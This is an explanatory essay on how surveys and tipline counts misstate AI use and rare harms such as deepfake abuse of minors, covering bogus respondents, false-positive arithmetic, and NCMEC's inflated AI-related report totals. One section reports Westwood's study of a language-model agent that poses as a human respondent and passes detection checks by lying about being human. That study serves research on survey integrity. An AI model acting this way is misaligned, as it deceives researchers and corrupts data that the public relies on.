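The best evidence on the size of these errors comes from questions whose answers are already known. In the summer of 2021, Pew Research Center gave the same questionnaire to 29,937 American adults, about 5,000 from each of three probability panels and three opt-in sources. It weighted all six samples the same way and compared them with 28 benchmarks, mostly from large government surveys. The probability panels were off by 2.6 percentage points on average and the opt-in samples by 5.8. For adults under 30, the average error was 3.6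 points in the probability panels and 11.2 in the opt-in samples. Pew had a stake in the outcome, since one of the probability panels was its own, but the other two did about as well.

The errors in the opt-in samples were often overestimates. According to Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples*, these samples overstated the share of adults who receive food stamps by 16 points, the share who vape on some days by 8, and the share who vape every day by 5. Questions about AI companions, like those about vaping, ask people to admit to a fairly new habit, so opt-in samples would probably overstate companion use too. The probability panels overstated voter turnout by 8 or 9 points, because people who agree to join a panel tend to be public-spirited. Two of the opt-in samples measured turnout to within a point.

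Pew Research Center attributes much of the opt-in error to "bogus respondents", who make little or no effort to answer truthfully and usually say yes. Pew asked 16 unrelated yes-or-no questions. In the opt-in samples, 8% of adults and 15% of those under 30 said yes to at least ten, compared with 1% to 2% in the probability panels.

In a 2022 opt-in survey, 12% of adults under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, although the true share rounds to zero. Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* cites this result in discussing a December 2023 opt-in poll in which 20% of adults under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked its own panel the question with the same wording in January 2024, 3% agreed. Some of the "young adults" in opt-in samples may not be young, since people can lie about their age to pass the screening questions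 and collect the reward.

Fake answers can create a false trend as well as distort a single estimate. Opt-in surveys by YouGov suggested that churchgoing among 18- to 34-year-olds in England and Wales had more than tripled between 2018 and 2024. Pew Research Center's *Has there been a Christian revival among young adults in the U.K.?* pointed out that a random-sample survey in Britain had put it at 8% in 2018 and 6% in 2024. In March 2026 YouGov admitted that its data were flawed. Mbakwe, a journalist at Premier Christian News, reported that someone at the company had failed to switch on the filters that catch people who live abroad, answer more than once or rush through. YouGov's sample had done best in Pew's earlier comparison, so a company's good record does not guarantee that its next survey will be reliable.

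### The blend behind the 72%

The companion survey consisted of 719 teenagers from AmeriSpeak and 341 from Prodege, an opt-in panel company. After raking, NORC applied its TrueNorth calibration, which adjusts the weights of the opt-in respondents until they resemble the population on characteristics correlated with the survey answers. This should be more accurate than demographic weighting alone, as long as NORC picked the right characteristics. SSRS, which sells a similar blend, warns that opt-in respondents also differ from the public in their media habits and life satisfaction, both of which are plausibly related to talking to chatbots. *The Accuracy of Measurements*, a comparison of American survey samples, found that blended samples were less accurate than probability samples but more accurate than opt-in samples, and that demographic weighting didn't change this order.

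Robb and Mann call their sample "nationally representative". Here that means the weighted sample matches American teenagers on the five raked traits and on whatever NORC used for the calibration. NORC did not draw everyone at random, and the sample may still have the wrong share of lonely teenagers or heavy internet users. All the interviews were in English. The 4.2-point margin of error depends on the calibration having worked, and according to the methodology notes, statisticians have no agreed way to calculate a margin of error when part of the sample is opt-in.

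Separate results for the two groups are not public, but the totals limit how far the opt-in group could have skewed the result. Overall, 758 teenagers said they had used a companion. Even if that included all 341 from Prodege, 417 of the 719 from AmeriSpeak, or 58%, also said they had. If the Prodege teenagers overstated their use by 11 points, the average error for young adults in Pew's opt-in samples, the combined figure would be less than four points too high. Both calculations ignore the weights. The opt-in panel is therefore a smaller worry for the 72% figure than the confusion over what counts as a companion.

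The survey's smaller figures are more fragile because they depend on fewer teenagers answering honestly. If 15% of the Prodege teenagers, or 51 people, had said yes to everything, they would make up only 7% of the companion users but more than half of the roughly 85 teenagers behind the 8% figure for romantic or flirtatious use. There is no evidence that this happened, and a list of boxes to tick probably attracts fewer false answers than a series of yes-or-no questions. NORC also removed 11 interviews for skipped questions, haste or identical answers throughout.

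Age adds a further difficulty. Researchers normally need a parent's permission to interview a minor, so they usually reach teenagers through an adult in the household. Robb and Mann don't describe how this worked in their survey, but it affects any survey of this kind:

- Teenagers in care, in custody or on the streets are hard to reach this way, and so are those whose parents are ill or on bad terms with them. They may have more reason than most to confide in a chatbot, so the survey could miss some of the worst cases.
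- Strict parents may refuse permission. If their children use AI less than others do, the figure for ordinary use comes out too high.
- A teenager who expects a parent to look over their shoulder may deny a romance with a chatbot.

These errors partly offset each other in estimates of overall use, but most of them are likely to make estimates of serious harm too low. One strength of the companion survey is that the AmeriSpeak teenagers answered it as part of a larger survey on several topics, so few families would have accepted or refused because of AI.

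### Respondents that are language models

Bogus respondents are often easy to catch because their answers make no sense. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (2025), Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether a language model could generate sensible answers. The test used a program with two layers. One reads the survey page and enters the answers, with simulated mouse movements and typing errors. The other is a language model, mainly OpenAI's o4-mini, that is given an invented identity (age, sex, race, education, income, state and party) and its earlier answers, and generates what such a person would say. Its prompt of about 500 words included general instructions to behave like a human but no guidance on individual questions.

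Westwood then gave it 20 attention checks from the research literature, such as instructions to pick a particular answer, and repeated each one with 300 identities. It made ten errors in 6,000 trials, a pass rate of 99.8%. Asked to type 17 if human and the first digits of pi if a language model, it always typed 17. It also declined 97.7% of tasks that are too hard for most people, such as writing FORTRAN code, where completing the task would have given it away. Each survey cost about five cents to complete, and the typical reward was $1.50.

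In most of these trials, however, Westwood ran only the language model, without the slower layer that operates the web page. The paper also documents complete runs on a real survey platform, but the program never had to join a commercial panel and remain there undetected. This is the main objection that Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) raise in *Reply to Westwood*. They distinguish between people who use AI to help with their answers, a program that completes a survey when given the link, and a program that remains undetected in a panel for months. Westwood showed that the second is possible. The panel companies' defences, which include checks on devices and on behaviour across many surveys, are aimed at the third.

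That is a good objection, though one of the five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it. The authors also complain that Westwood withheld the code. According to Westwood's paper, the analysis code is public, and Westwood held back only the scripts that submit survey answers.

Two preprints from 2026 disagree about how many survey respondents are actually AI. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. On Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 11% to 16% appeared to be automated. Everywhere else the share was 1% or less, and the flagged responses looked more like old-fashioned scripts than language models. Prolific funded this study and built the detector. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) reports that the detector flagged all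 125 surveys completed by AI agents and none of the 124 completed by humans. Westwood objects that nobody outside Prolific can check the detector. The participants also had high approval ratings from earlier work, so an ordinary sample could be worse.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* gives much higher numbers. On seven platforms, between 6% and 41% of participants failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people who took them in person. Some of those who failed online may have been human, because someone half-watching television at home may fail a test they would pass in front of a researcher. Even so, the range from 1% to 41% is too wide for any general estimate. It is more useful to ask which company supplied a sample and how it checks its members.

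Companies have tightened those checks. CloudResearch requires a government identity document and a matching selfie before anyone can take surveys on its panel. *The AI agent debate in online research* (Bradley, 2026) describes Prolific's identity checks and its offer to refund twice the cost of any response from an AI agent. Bradley, who runs Prolific, also argues that careless humans are the more pressing problem. The study that Prolific funded supports this, finding that differences between types of platform in the quality of human respondents matter several times more than AI. But Westwood notes that an identity check can't guarantee that the person who passed it completes the survey.

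Probability panels are better protected than opt-in surveys, mainly because cheating on them earns so little. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2026), Courtney Kennedy, who oversees its survey methods, estimates that someone with five fake accounts could earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys. A member of Pew's panel who had AI answer the questions would earn about $22.

Bogus human respondents say yes to almost anything, but Westwood's AI program never claimed to have visited the moon or committed murder. It also refused to endorse two statements on a scale that measures a wish for chaos. Unless instructed otherwise, AI respondents would therefore probably deny rare or shameful experiences and lower the figures on AI harms.

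### When an opt-in sample is good enough

Opt-in samples work best in experiments. Suppose a split test compares two wordings of a question, and 20% of honest respondents would say yes to one and 30% to the other. If 10% of the people in each half of the sample say yes to everything, the results are 28% and 37%. Both figures are much too high, but the difference between them is nine points instead of ten, so the conclusion still holds. A split test of the companion definition would have worked reasonably well even on an opt-in panel.

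Westwood also warns that a language model can infer an experiment's purpose and give the expected answer. In one classic experiment, people are less willing to support an American military strike on a country if it is a democracy. The difference was 9 points among human respondents and 34 among synthetic ones. But it takes heavy contamination to ruin an experiment, and if 5% of the sample were synthetic, the measured difference would rise only from 9 points to about 10.

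Comparisons between groups that respondents put themselves into are much less safe. The Holocaust poll seemed to show that young adults stood out, but Pew's own panel found 3% in every age group. The comparison that matters most in debates over AI harms, between people who use chatbots and people who don't, has the same weakness. In a hypothetical survey of 1,000 people, 50 say yes to every question. Among the 950 who answer honestly, 20% use AI companions, and 2% have a rare mental health problem whether they use companions or not. In the results, 22% of companion users would appear to have the problem, compared with 2% of everyone else, and the 50 careless respondents would account for the whole elevenfold difference.

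Opt-in samples are worst at estimating how common a rare behaviour is. NORC, which has a commercial interest because it sells access to a probability panel, warns of recent cases in which probability surveys gave an estimate of 5% and opt-in samples gave 45% to 55%. Pew Research Center accepts that the two kinds of sample may give similar results for common opinions among all adults, such as approval of the president. A rough opt-in estimate of something as common as having tried a chatbot may also be usable, if an error of five or ten points wouldn't change the argument.

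A random sample alone doesn't guarantee an accurate figure, though. In February 2026, a survey on SSRS's probability panel found that 52% of American adults had used an AI platform in the past week, as PPC Land reported. The same month, Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) put the share who ever use chatbots at about half. Weekly users should be considerably fewer than people who ever use chatbots, so the panels or the questions must have differed in a way that random selection didn't correct.

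## Why surveys misstate rare and stigmatised harms

Even in a perfect random sample, a few people give the wrong answer. If the question is whether they have ever tried a chatbot, their mistakes change the result by a percentage point or two. If it is about something that has happened to one teenager in 200, mistakes can make up most of the "yes" answers, because for every victim who might wrongly say no, there are 199 other teenagers who might wrongly say yes.

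### How false yeses swamp a rare harm

For a survey question about a harm, sensitivity is the share of victims who say yes, and specificity is the share of everyone else who say no. If *p* is the true share of victims, then

observed share = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

The formula adds the victims who say yes to the non-victims who say yes. Suppose that 0.5% of teenagers are victims, that 90% of victims say so, and that 98% of the others correctly say no. Out of 10,000 teenagers, 50 are victims, and 45 of them say yes. Of the 9,950 others, 2% also say yes, which is 199 people. The survey therefore counts 244 victims, or 2.4%, which is nearly five times the true number. Fewer than one in five of the people it counts are actually victims.

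The table shows what the same question would report for harms that are more or less common, with specificity at 98% throughout.

| True share of victims | Reported share if 90% of victims say yes | Reported share if only 50% do |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| 0.5% | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| 5% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| 20% | 19.6% | 11.6% |
| 50% | 46% | 26% |

When a harm is rare, almost all the yes answers in a survey come from people who haven't experienced it, so victims' willingness to disclose it barely affects the result. Even a fivefold rise in the harm's true prevalence, from 0.1% to 0.5%, raises the survey figure by only about a third of a percentage point. When a harm affects a fifth of the population or more, concealment by victims causes more error than false yes answers.

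Epidemiologists can correct for both errors with a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. It is the same equation solved for *p*:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the numbers above, this gives (0.0244 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or 0.0044 / 0.88, which is the 0.5% we started from.

The correction, however, requires an accurate value for the specificity. If a researcher assumes it is 99% when it is really 98%, the corrected figure comes out at 1.6%, more than three times the true figure. An assumed value of 97% gives minus 0.6%, which is impossible. Nobody knows the specificity of a question about deepfakes to within a percentage point, since measuring it would require a large group of teenagers who are known not to be victims. Even with the right value, 1,000 interviews would leave a margin of about 1.1 percentage points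 on either side of the corrected 0.5%.

### Millions of gun defences

The best-known demonstration of this problem is a survey from the early 1990s, in which the criminologists Gary Kleck and Marc Gertz asked nearly 5,000 American adults whether they had used a gun to defend themselves. Marginal Revolution's *Defensive Gun Use and the Difficult Statistics of Rare Events* (2018) gives their result as about 1.3% of adults in a typical year. With roughly 190 million adults, that comes to 2.5 million defensive gun uses a year. Gun advocates repeated this number widely, and it came up in Congress.

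Hemenway (1997), in *Survey Research and Self-Defense Gun Use*, argued that the estimate of 2.5 million defensive gun uses a year was far too high. It rests on the 1.3% of respondents who said yes, or about 65 people in a sample of 5,000. The National Crime Victimization Survey, a large US government survey, suggests about 100,000 uses a year, according to the American public broadcaster WSKG (2018). That would be two or three people in the sample. About 62 false yeses among 5,000 respondents would therefore turn 100,000 into 2.5 million, and a question with a specificity of 98.7% would produce them. According to Philip Cook, another researcher cited by WSKG, about as many Americans have said that aliens abducted them.

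*Defensive Gun Uses*, a paper based on a later national telephone survey, points out that a small share of false reports can produce a substantial overestimate even if everyone who really used a gun in self-defence conceals it. People's reluctance to talk about the subject therefore doesn't rule out an overestimate.

Kleck and Gertz (1997) replied that Hemenway hadn't provided "a scintilla of credible supporting evidence" for the false yeses. This is a fair objection to Hemenway's arithmetic, which shows that a small error rate could have produced their figure but not that it did. Hemenway's comparison with other records is stronger evidence. About a third of the reported gun uses were against burglars, which implies that people used guns in defence in some 845,000 burglaries a year. Only about 1.3 million burglaries a year took place while someone was certainly at home, so victims would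 have had to use guns in about 65% of them, though fewer than half of American households owned a gun.

The government survey asks about self-defence only after a respondent has reported a crime, which limits false positives but can miss real cases. The true number could therefore be well above 100,000, but it can't be close to 2.5 million if the burglary figures are even roughly right.

### Where false yeses come from

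Some respondents misunderstand the question. In Thorn's survey of deepfake nudes, only 31% of teenagers had heard the term. The questionnaire included an explanation, but a teenager who read it quickly might still count a crude face swap or a joke filter. Other respondents tap the wrong box or answer at random, and opt-in panels also attract people who say yes to almost anything to get the reward.

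Telescoping, or misremembering when something happened, also produces false yeses, and for rare events it mostly raises the estimate. If 1% of people had some experience in the past year and 5% had it earlier, five times as many people could wrongly move it into the year as could wrongly move it out. An interviewee in WNYC Studios' *Myth behind defensive gun ownership* adds that gun owners may embellish a story to look better to an interviewer.

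Teenagers may also give false answers because they find it funny. In a large American school survey, 253 students said they used an artificial limb. Interviewers later visited them at home and found that nearly all of them did not. Robinson-Cimpian (2014), in *Inaccurate Estimation of Disparities Due to Mischievous Responders*, proposed a way to find such students without visiting anyone. A researcher picks several unrelated questions on which one answer is very rare, such as being blind or having several children, and looks for students who give many of these rare answers. If a finding shrinks or disappears when those students are left out, it probably depended on them. Some of the reported differences between gay and straight students shrank in this way, because students who falsely said they were blind also falsely said they were gay and gave false answers to the other questions.

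The method can't prove that any particular student was joking, since a few teenagers really are blind. It will also miss a joker who gives only one false answer.

### Concealment

The opposite error occurs when a victim answers no. *Disrupting Harm in Brazil* (2026), a study of sexual abuse involving technology by INTERPOL, UNICEF and the child protection network ECPAT, found that in 34% of the cases children described, they had told nobody before the study. The most common reasons were not knowing whom to tell, embarrassment, and fear that no one would believe them.

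Those children did report the abuse in the survey. To make this easier, they entered their answers to the sensitive questions on a tablet instead of speaking to the interviewer. But a child who also hid the abuse in the survey does not appear in the 34% or any other figure, so the survey's data can't be used to work out what share of abused children it identified.

Researchers can get around some concealment with a list experiment. They split the sample at random and give one half a list of, say, four harmless statements, and the other half the same list plus the sensitive statement. Respondents report how many of the statements are true of them but not which ones, so no one has to admit to the sensitive one. If the first group averages 1.80 and the second 1.95, about 15% of people must have counted the sensitive statement.

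List experiments produce very noisy estimates because the answers to the harmless statements vary too. If individual counts typically differ from the average by about one, a list experiment with 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 12 points. That is precise enough to tell whether 30% or 60% of students cheat, but useless for a harm that affects 1% of teenagers. Reducing the margin to one point would take more than 150,000 respondents.

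Another indirect method is to ask people about others. *Underreporting of AI Use* (Ling and Imas, 2025) surveyed university students. About 60% said they used AI, but they estimated that about 90% of their peers did. If the figure for peers is right, a direct question has a sensitivity of only about two-thirds, even for something as mild as using ChatGPT for coursework. Students may also overestimate their peers' use, so the real gap could be smaller. False yeses would do little to offset concealment here, because if 90% of students use AI, only the other 10% could wrongly claim to.

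### Thorn's one in 17

Sexual deepfakes of minors are both rare and stigmatised, so the two errors push survey estimates in opposite directions. Thorn ran its survey online between 27 September and 7 October 2024. Of the 1,200 respondents, 724 were aged 13 to 17 and were recruited through their parents or guardians. The survey asked whether, to the best of their knowledge, anyone had ever made deepfake nudes of them. Eighty-two said yes, including 45 of the teenagers, which the report gives as 6% of teenagers, or one in 17. Allowing for sampling error alone, the figure for teenagers could be anywhere from about 4% to 8%.

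Thorn expects under-reporting, because victims may be ashamed or may not know that the images exist. The details of the answers point more towards false yeses:

- The highest rate among teenagers was for boys aged 13 and 14, at 10%, compared with 4% of girls that age. Yet of the 24 respondents who admitted making deepfake nudes of someone else, 74% had made them of girls or women.
- Among boys aged 15 to 17 the rate was 5%. The question asked about their whole lives, so one would expect older boys to report at least as much as younger ones. The difference is small enough to be chance, since the 10% is only about 15 boys.
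- Ten percent of the teenage boys said they had used Grindr, a dating app for gay and bisexual men that bans minors. That is about 37 boys, in a sample with only 77 LGBTQ+ teenagers of any gender.
- Thirty percent of the teenage victims said they had reported the person to the police.

Thorn calls for more research into the younger boys' experiences and notes that its dating app figures match those from its earlier surveys. The figures might match because they are accurate, or because 13-year-old boys give the same false answers as a joke each year. Thorn could test this with Robinson-Cimpian's method by checking how many of the boys who say they use Grindr also say they were victims.

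We can use the answer about the police for a check like the one on burglaries. The United States has roughly 21 million people aged 13 to 17. If 6% of them were victims and 30% of those went to the police, there would have been nearly 400,000 police reports, most of them presumably in the few years since the tools became easy to use. No national count exists to compare this with, and the 30% is uncertain because it comes from only 45 people, but it is hard to believe that so many reports would have gone unnoticed. In Britain, under-18s can report sexual images of themselves for removal, and hundreds have said the images were fake, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. That count is a minimum because it leaves out victims who did not report.

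The more false yeses there are, the further the 6% would fall. If 90% of victims say yes, the true share is 4.5% when 2% of other teenagers also say yes, and 1.2% when 5% do. A 5% rate would be very high for a careful survey, but the Pew Research Center's tests with absurd questions suggest it would not be for young people in an online sample. False yeses probably outweigh concealment in Thorn's figure, so the share of teenagers who know of a deepfake nude of themselves is probably below 6%. No one knows what share have been targeted without being aware of it.

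The 2% who said they had made such images of someone else are harder to judge, because the true share could be higher or lower. Making a sexual deepfake of a minor is a crime, so many who had done it probably hid it, and 7% of respondents said they knew someone who had done it. But the 2% consists of 24 people out of 1,200, and a few joke answers could account for many of them.

### From about 200 children to 1.2 million

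The most widely quoted figure on this subject comes from UNICEF's February 2026 statement, *Deepfake abuse is abuse*. According to UNICEF, at least 1.2 million children in 11 countries "disclosed" that someone had turned their images into sexually explicit deepfakes in the past year.

Probably around 200 children disclosed this on an interviewer's tablet. UNICEF and the polling company Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 internet users aged 12 to 17 in each country, visiting randomly selected households. UNICEF then multiplied each country's percentage by its estimate of how many children that age use the internet, based on UN population data and rates of internet use.

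UNICEF Innocenti's *Through Children's Eyes* (2026) gives results for nine of the countries. Children read the statement "Someone used Artificial Intelligence to create fake sexual images or videos of me" and chose an answer on a scale from "Never" to "Very often". Any answer except "Never" counted as a yes. The shares range from 0.4% in Montenegro to 4.3% in North Macedonia, and the national counts add up to 1,114,012 children.

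That seven-digit total comes without a margin of error, so the intervals in the next table are rough calculations from the published percentages. They assume 1,000 interviews per country (1,029 in Brazil). They also assume double the usual variance, because interviewers visited clusters of homes and neighbours tend to resemble each other. The numbers of children who said yes are calculated without survey weighting.

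| Country | Share who said yes | Children who said yes | Estimated victims | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 3.0% | 31 | 500,000 | 260,000–750,000 |
| Pakistan | 1.2% | 12 | 280,000 | 50,000–510,000 |
| Mexico | 1.4% | 14 | 180,000 | 50,000–310,000 |
| Six smaller countries | 0.4–4.3% | 122 | 150,000 | 90,000–210,000 |
| **All nine** | | **about 180** | **1.1 million** | **750,000–1.5 million** |

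Brazil, Pakistan and Mexico account for 86% of the estimated victims, and the estimates for those countries are based on about 57 children who answered yes. Each of the 12 who did so in Pakistan represents about 24,000 children, so if five of them had tapped yes by mistake, the total would be about 120,000 too high. UNICEF also says in its statement that the share reaches one in 25 in some countries. In the September data, those countries are the Dominican Republic and North Macedonia, which together account for less than 5% of the victims.

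Multiplying by the population is the only way to get a national number from a survey, and it works well for common experiences. *Online sexual violence affects 1 in 5 adolescents in Brazil* (Freire, 2026) reported three million victims from the same Brazilian interviews. That figure covers a much broader group of experiences, the most common of which was receiving unwanted sexual content. By the same method, its interval is about 2.5 to 3.6 million, or roughly a fifth either way, compared with about half either way for the AI images in Brazil.

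Changing what counts as abuse can matter far more than either interval. Safe Online, which funds the Disrupting Harm project, says on its web page *Disrupting Harm* that 1% of children in Viet Nam and 20% in the Philippines suffered any such abuse, based on the first round of surveys. UNICEF Innocenti's September report applies a new seven-part measure to the same round of surveys and gets 6% and 43%. In Pakistan, that measure gives an estimate of 1.2 million victims of all kinds, while UNICEF's *Disrupting Harm in Pakistan* estimates 1.5 million. The estimates probably differ because the seven-part measure leaves out two questions, on AI images and on threats to share sexual images.

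These surveys probably had fewer people answering as a joke than Thorn's did. An interviewer was in the home, and nobody had signed up for rewards. In Pakistan, only 0.1% of children said that someone had shared sexual images of them without permission, a figure that would be higher if many had been saying yes to everything.

The low results also limit how common false yeses can be, since a survey can't contain more false yeses than yeses. In Montenegro, Armenia and Serbia, 0.6% of children or fewer said someone had made AI images of them. Allowing for chance, the rate of false yeses in those countries is unlikely to be much above 1%. Even so, if 0.5% of children in all nine countries said yes by mistake, the total would fall from 1.1 million to about 800,000, and if 1% did, it would fall to about 500,000.

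Correcting for concealment could raise the estimate just as much. If nobody falsely answered yes and half of the victims answered no, the true total would be 2.2 million. UNICEF Innocenti warns that children may not know about images of themselves, and that stigma and willingness to disclose differ between countries. In Pakistan, for instance, a girl may have a great deal to lose if her family learns of such an image.

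The evidence doesn't show which error is larger in this case, but UNICEF's accounts of the project mention only under-reporting. UNICEF's *1 in 5 children across 21 countries have experienced tech-facilitated sexual exploitation* (2026) says that the true scale of abuse is probably far higher because children under-report, and Safe Online's *Disrupting Harm in Mexico* (2026) makes the same point about its national figure. That may well be right for unwanted sexual content, which affects many children. For AI images, "at least 1.2 million" treats a middle estimate as a minimum. ECPAT, INTERPOL and UNICEF are more careful in their report on Brazil, which states that the survey "does not intend to measure prevalence".

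### Advice about feelings

In early 2025, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, asked 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21 whether they had used generative AI for advice or help when feeling sad, angry or nervous. *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults* (McBain and colleagues, 2025) reports that 13.1% had, which the researchers scaled up in the same way to about 5.4 million people.

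This estimate is based on about 139 yes answers, more than twice the combined number for AI images in Brazil, Pakistan and Mexico. If the variance is again doubled, the interval is about 10% to 16%, or 4.2 to 6.6 million people. False yeses distort this estimate much less than they distort the AI-image estimates. If 90% of real users say yes and 2% of everyone else does too, the corrected figure is 12.6%, or 5.2 million. If only 70% of real users say yes and the 2% stays the same, it is 16.3%, or 6.7 million.

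Concealment is probably the larger error, since some teenagers won't admit to needing help and those who live at home may worry about a parent seeing the answer. RAND's result is close to the 12% that both Robb and Mann and the Pew Research Center found for emotional support among 13- to 17-year-olds, although RAND's respondents include young adults, who use chatbots this way more often. We know less about how serious these 5.4 million people's problems were, because RAND's question, like Pew's on emotional support, covers everything from everyday nerves to a crisis.

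## Counts from tiplines, incident lists and test prompts

Tiplines also count AI-made abuse images, using reports from companies and the public. Unlike survey results, which rely on respondents' memory and honesty, tipline totals depend on who reports, how hard those people look, and what they mean by the boxes they tick on the report form.

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a nonprofit that Congress set up, runs the main American tipline, the CyberTipline. US law requires online companies to report to it any suspected child sexual abuse material they come across. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 21.3 million reports for the year. Members of the public made about 170,000 of them and five companies made more than three-quarters, so a change in one company's reporting practices can change the national figure.

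### 380,000 reports from Amazon

NCMEC received 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 485,000 in the first half of 2025. The New York Times published the 2025 figure that July under the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". According to Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*, the newspaper added a correction a day later, saying that the total also included attempts to create such material. The correction was still wrong about most of the reports, because 380,000 came from Amazon and concerned neither AI-generated material nor attempts to create it.

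Bloomberg published the explanation in January 2026, in an investigation that The Star reprinted as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*. Amazon had scanned its AI training data for known abuse images before training its models. Its software reduced each file to a short code, called a hash, and compared it with the hashes of known images of real victims. Amazon removed the matches and reported them to NCMEC. A spokesperson said that none of the reports were of AI-generated material, and that the company had deliberately set a loose threshold for a match, which "yields a high percentage of false positives".

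At least 78% of the reports behind the headline therefore had nothing to do with AI-generated images. The mistake was easy to make because NCMEC's reporting form had a single "Generative AI" checkbox. Companies ticked it for new images made with AI, typed requests for such images, known abuse photographs that users had uploaded to a chatbot, and old photographs in training data. They could explain why they had ticked it in a text box, but didn't have to.

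In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn argues that NCMEC should have foreseen the misunderstanding. When Pfefferkorn interviewed NCMEC in February 2025 for a study of AI-generated abuse material, it already knew that companies used the box to mean different things. Yet it released the totals without a breakdown and left the misunderstanding uncorrected for six months. The letter also criticises Amazon for sending hundreds of thousands of reports that nobody could use.

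NCMEC replied by the next day. It said it was modernising the reporting system to allow more detail, which would take several years, but that a report can only be as good as the information a company chooses to enter. Amazon's reports had contained neither the file nor its hash. NCMEC's reply is a reasonable defence of the reporting form, but it doesn't explain why NCMEC publicised the total. Amazon told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that these reports would lack the details needed to act on them. NCMEC says it learned about the false positives only in January 2026.

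Almost all of the reports turned out to be false positives. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley in April, Amazon (2026) said it had made 1,098,047 reports from training data in 2025. Its staff had since reviewed them and confirmed 4,376 as abuse material. The company retracted the other 1,093,671, or 99.6%. These figures made Bloomberg's story about a "high volume" of abuse material in the training data out of date within three months.

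Amazon says it scanned billions of files. If that means at least two billion, the matching software wrongly flagged at most about one file in 1,800, a specificity of over 99.9%. Its precision was still only 0.4% because the confirmed abuse images made up at most about two in every million files. The disease test with 99% specificity had the same problem on a smaller scale.

### What remains without Amazon

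NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops*, published in March 2026, breaks down the year's AI-related reports. A later version of NCMEC's web page *Generative AI (GAI)* drops Amazon's reports from the total and changes one other number. Most of the figures are minimums, such as "more than 12,000".

| Type of report, 2025 | March 2026 | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon AI Services | 1,100,000 | – |
| Abuse material that other companies found in training data | 12,000 | 12,000 |
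| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded image and a text prompt | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without a text prompt | 145,000 | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Some link to AI, but too little information to say what | 133,000 | 200,000 |
| **Total that NCMEC gives** | **1.5 million** | **400,000** |

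In March, subtracting the Amazon reports from the total left 400,000, but the other categories added up to only 330,000. The later version closes the gap by adding 67,000 reports to the last category, so about half of the non-Amazon reports are now unexplained.

NCMEC's annual report uses a figure of 182,000 for offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI abuse material, which is the sum of the 7,000, the 30,000 and the 145,000. The 145,000 is doubtful because the later version describes these users as having used AI "to engage or alter" an abuse file, which might cover someone who uploaded an old photograph to a chatbot and got nothing back. That person may well be dangerous, but no new image would exist. Depending on the definition, the number of reports of AI-generated abuse material in 2025 ranges from 7,000 to 182,000, plus an unknown share of the 200,000.

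Even without Amazon's reports, the total grew a great deal. Measuring that growth means removing them from 2024 as well as 2025, since the 2024 total probably included them. Amazon reported 30,744 items from AI datasets and hosted models that year, and Pfefferkorn gives almost the same number of reports from the Amazon AI Services account. If Amazon ticked the box for all of them, other companies and the public accounted for about 36,000 of the 67,000 reports in 2024, and the rise to 400,000 in 2025 was elevenfold. Removing Amazon from 2025 alone gives a sixfold rise, and leaving it in both years gives a 22-fold rise.

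Some of Amazon's critics overcorrected. The head of the CyberTipline told Bloomberg that AI-related reports from everyone except Amazon came in "really, really small volumes", and Pfefferkorn took this as good news about AI-generated material in general. The remark may have referred only to reports about training data. Two months later, NCMEC's breakdown showed hundreds of thousands of reports from other sources.

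Reports can increase without any increase in abuse, however. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI submitted about 75,000 of the 105,000 AI-related reports that came from sources other than Amazon. A company that gains users, or starts checking uploads more thoroughly, will report more even if its users behave as before. Changes in the law have the same effect. Online platforms sent NCMEC 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, after a 2024 law made such reports compulsory. NCMEC attributes the twelvefold rise to the law and regards the new figure as more realistic.

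The checkbox also misses cases. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent in files had marked only about 11,000. The staff's count is better evidence than any of the report totals because staff looked at the files. The count is still small compared with other abuse material. Even if staff had labelled all 158,000 in 2025, they would be about 1% of the 14.6 million files that NCMEC labelled that year.

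None of these totals is a count of children. Only 48% of the images that companies sent in 2025 were unique, and pictures of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. NCMEC knows of more than 275 identified victims of AI-generated abuse material, which is a firm minimum but gives little indication of the total number of victims.

### Looking at every image

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), the British charity that receives removal requests from under-18s, counts differently, in that its analysts assess each report and record what they find. According to the IWF's *Annual Report 2025*, they assessed 451,210 reports that year and confirmed that 311,610 (69%) contained or led to abuse material. If a company sent the IWF a million false matches, the number of reports assessed would rise but the number confirmed would not.

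IWF analysts recorded 449,298 images of child sexual abuse in 2025. The IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* reports that 4,586 of them, or 1%, were AI-generated. This percentage has a known denominator, but it covers only the images that reached the IWF, not all the images in circulation.

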